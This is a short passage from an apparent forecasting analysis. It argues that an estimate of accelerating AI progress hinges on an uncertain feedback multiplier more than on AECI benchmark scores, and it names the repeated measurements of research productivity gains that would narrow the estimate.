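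The estimate depends far more on that multiplier than on the AECI scores. Changing the chance of a real rise from 66% to 97% moves the middle figure only from 17% to 24%. We can't infer the multiplier from the scores, because a steady new slope and one that keeps getting steeper would look much alike after a year. Better evidence would come from repeated measurements of how much each gain in capability raises research productivity, and of how much harder the next gain is to find.
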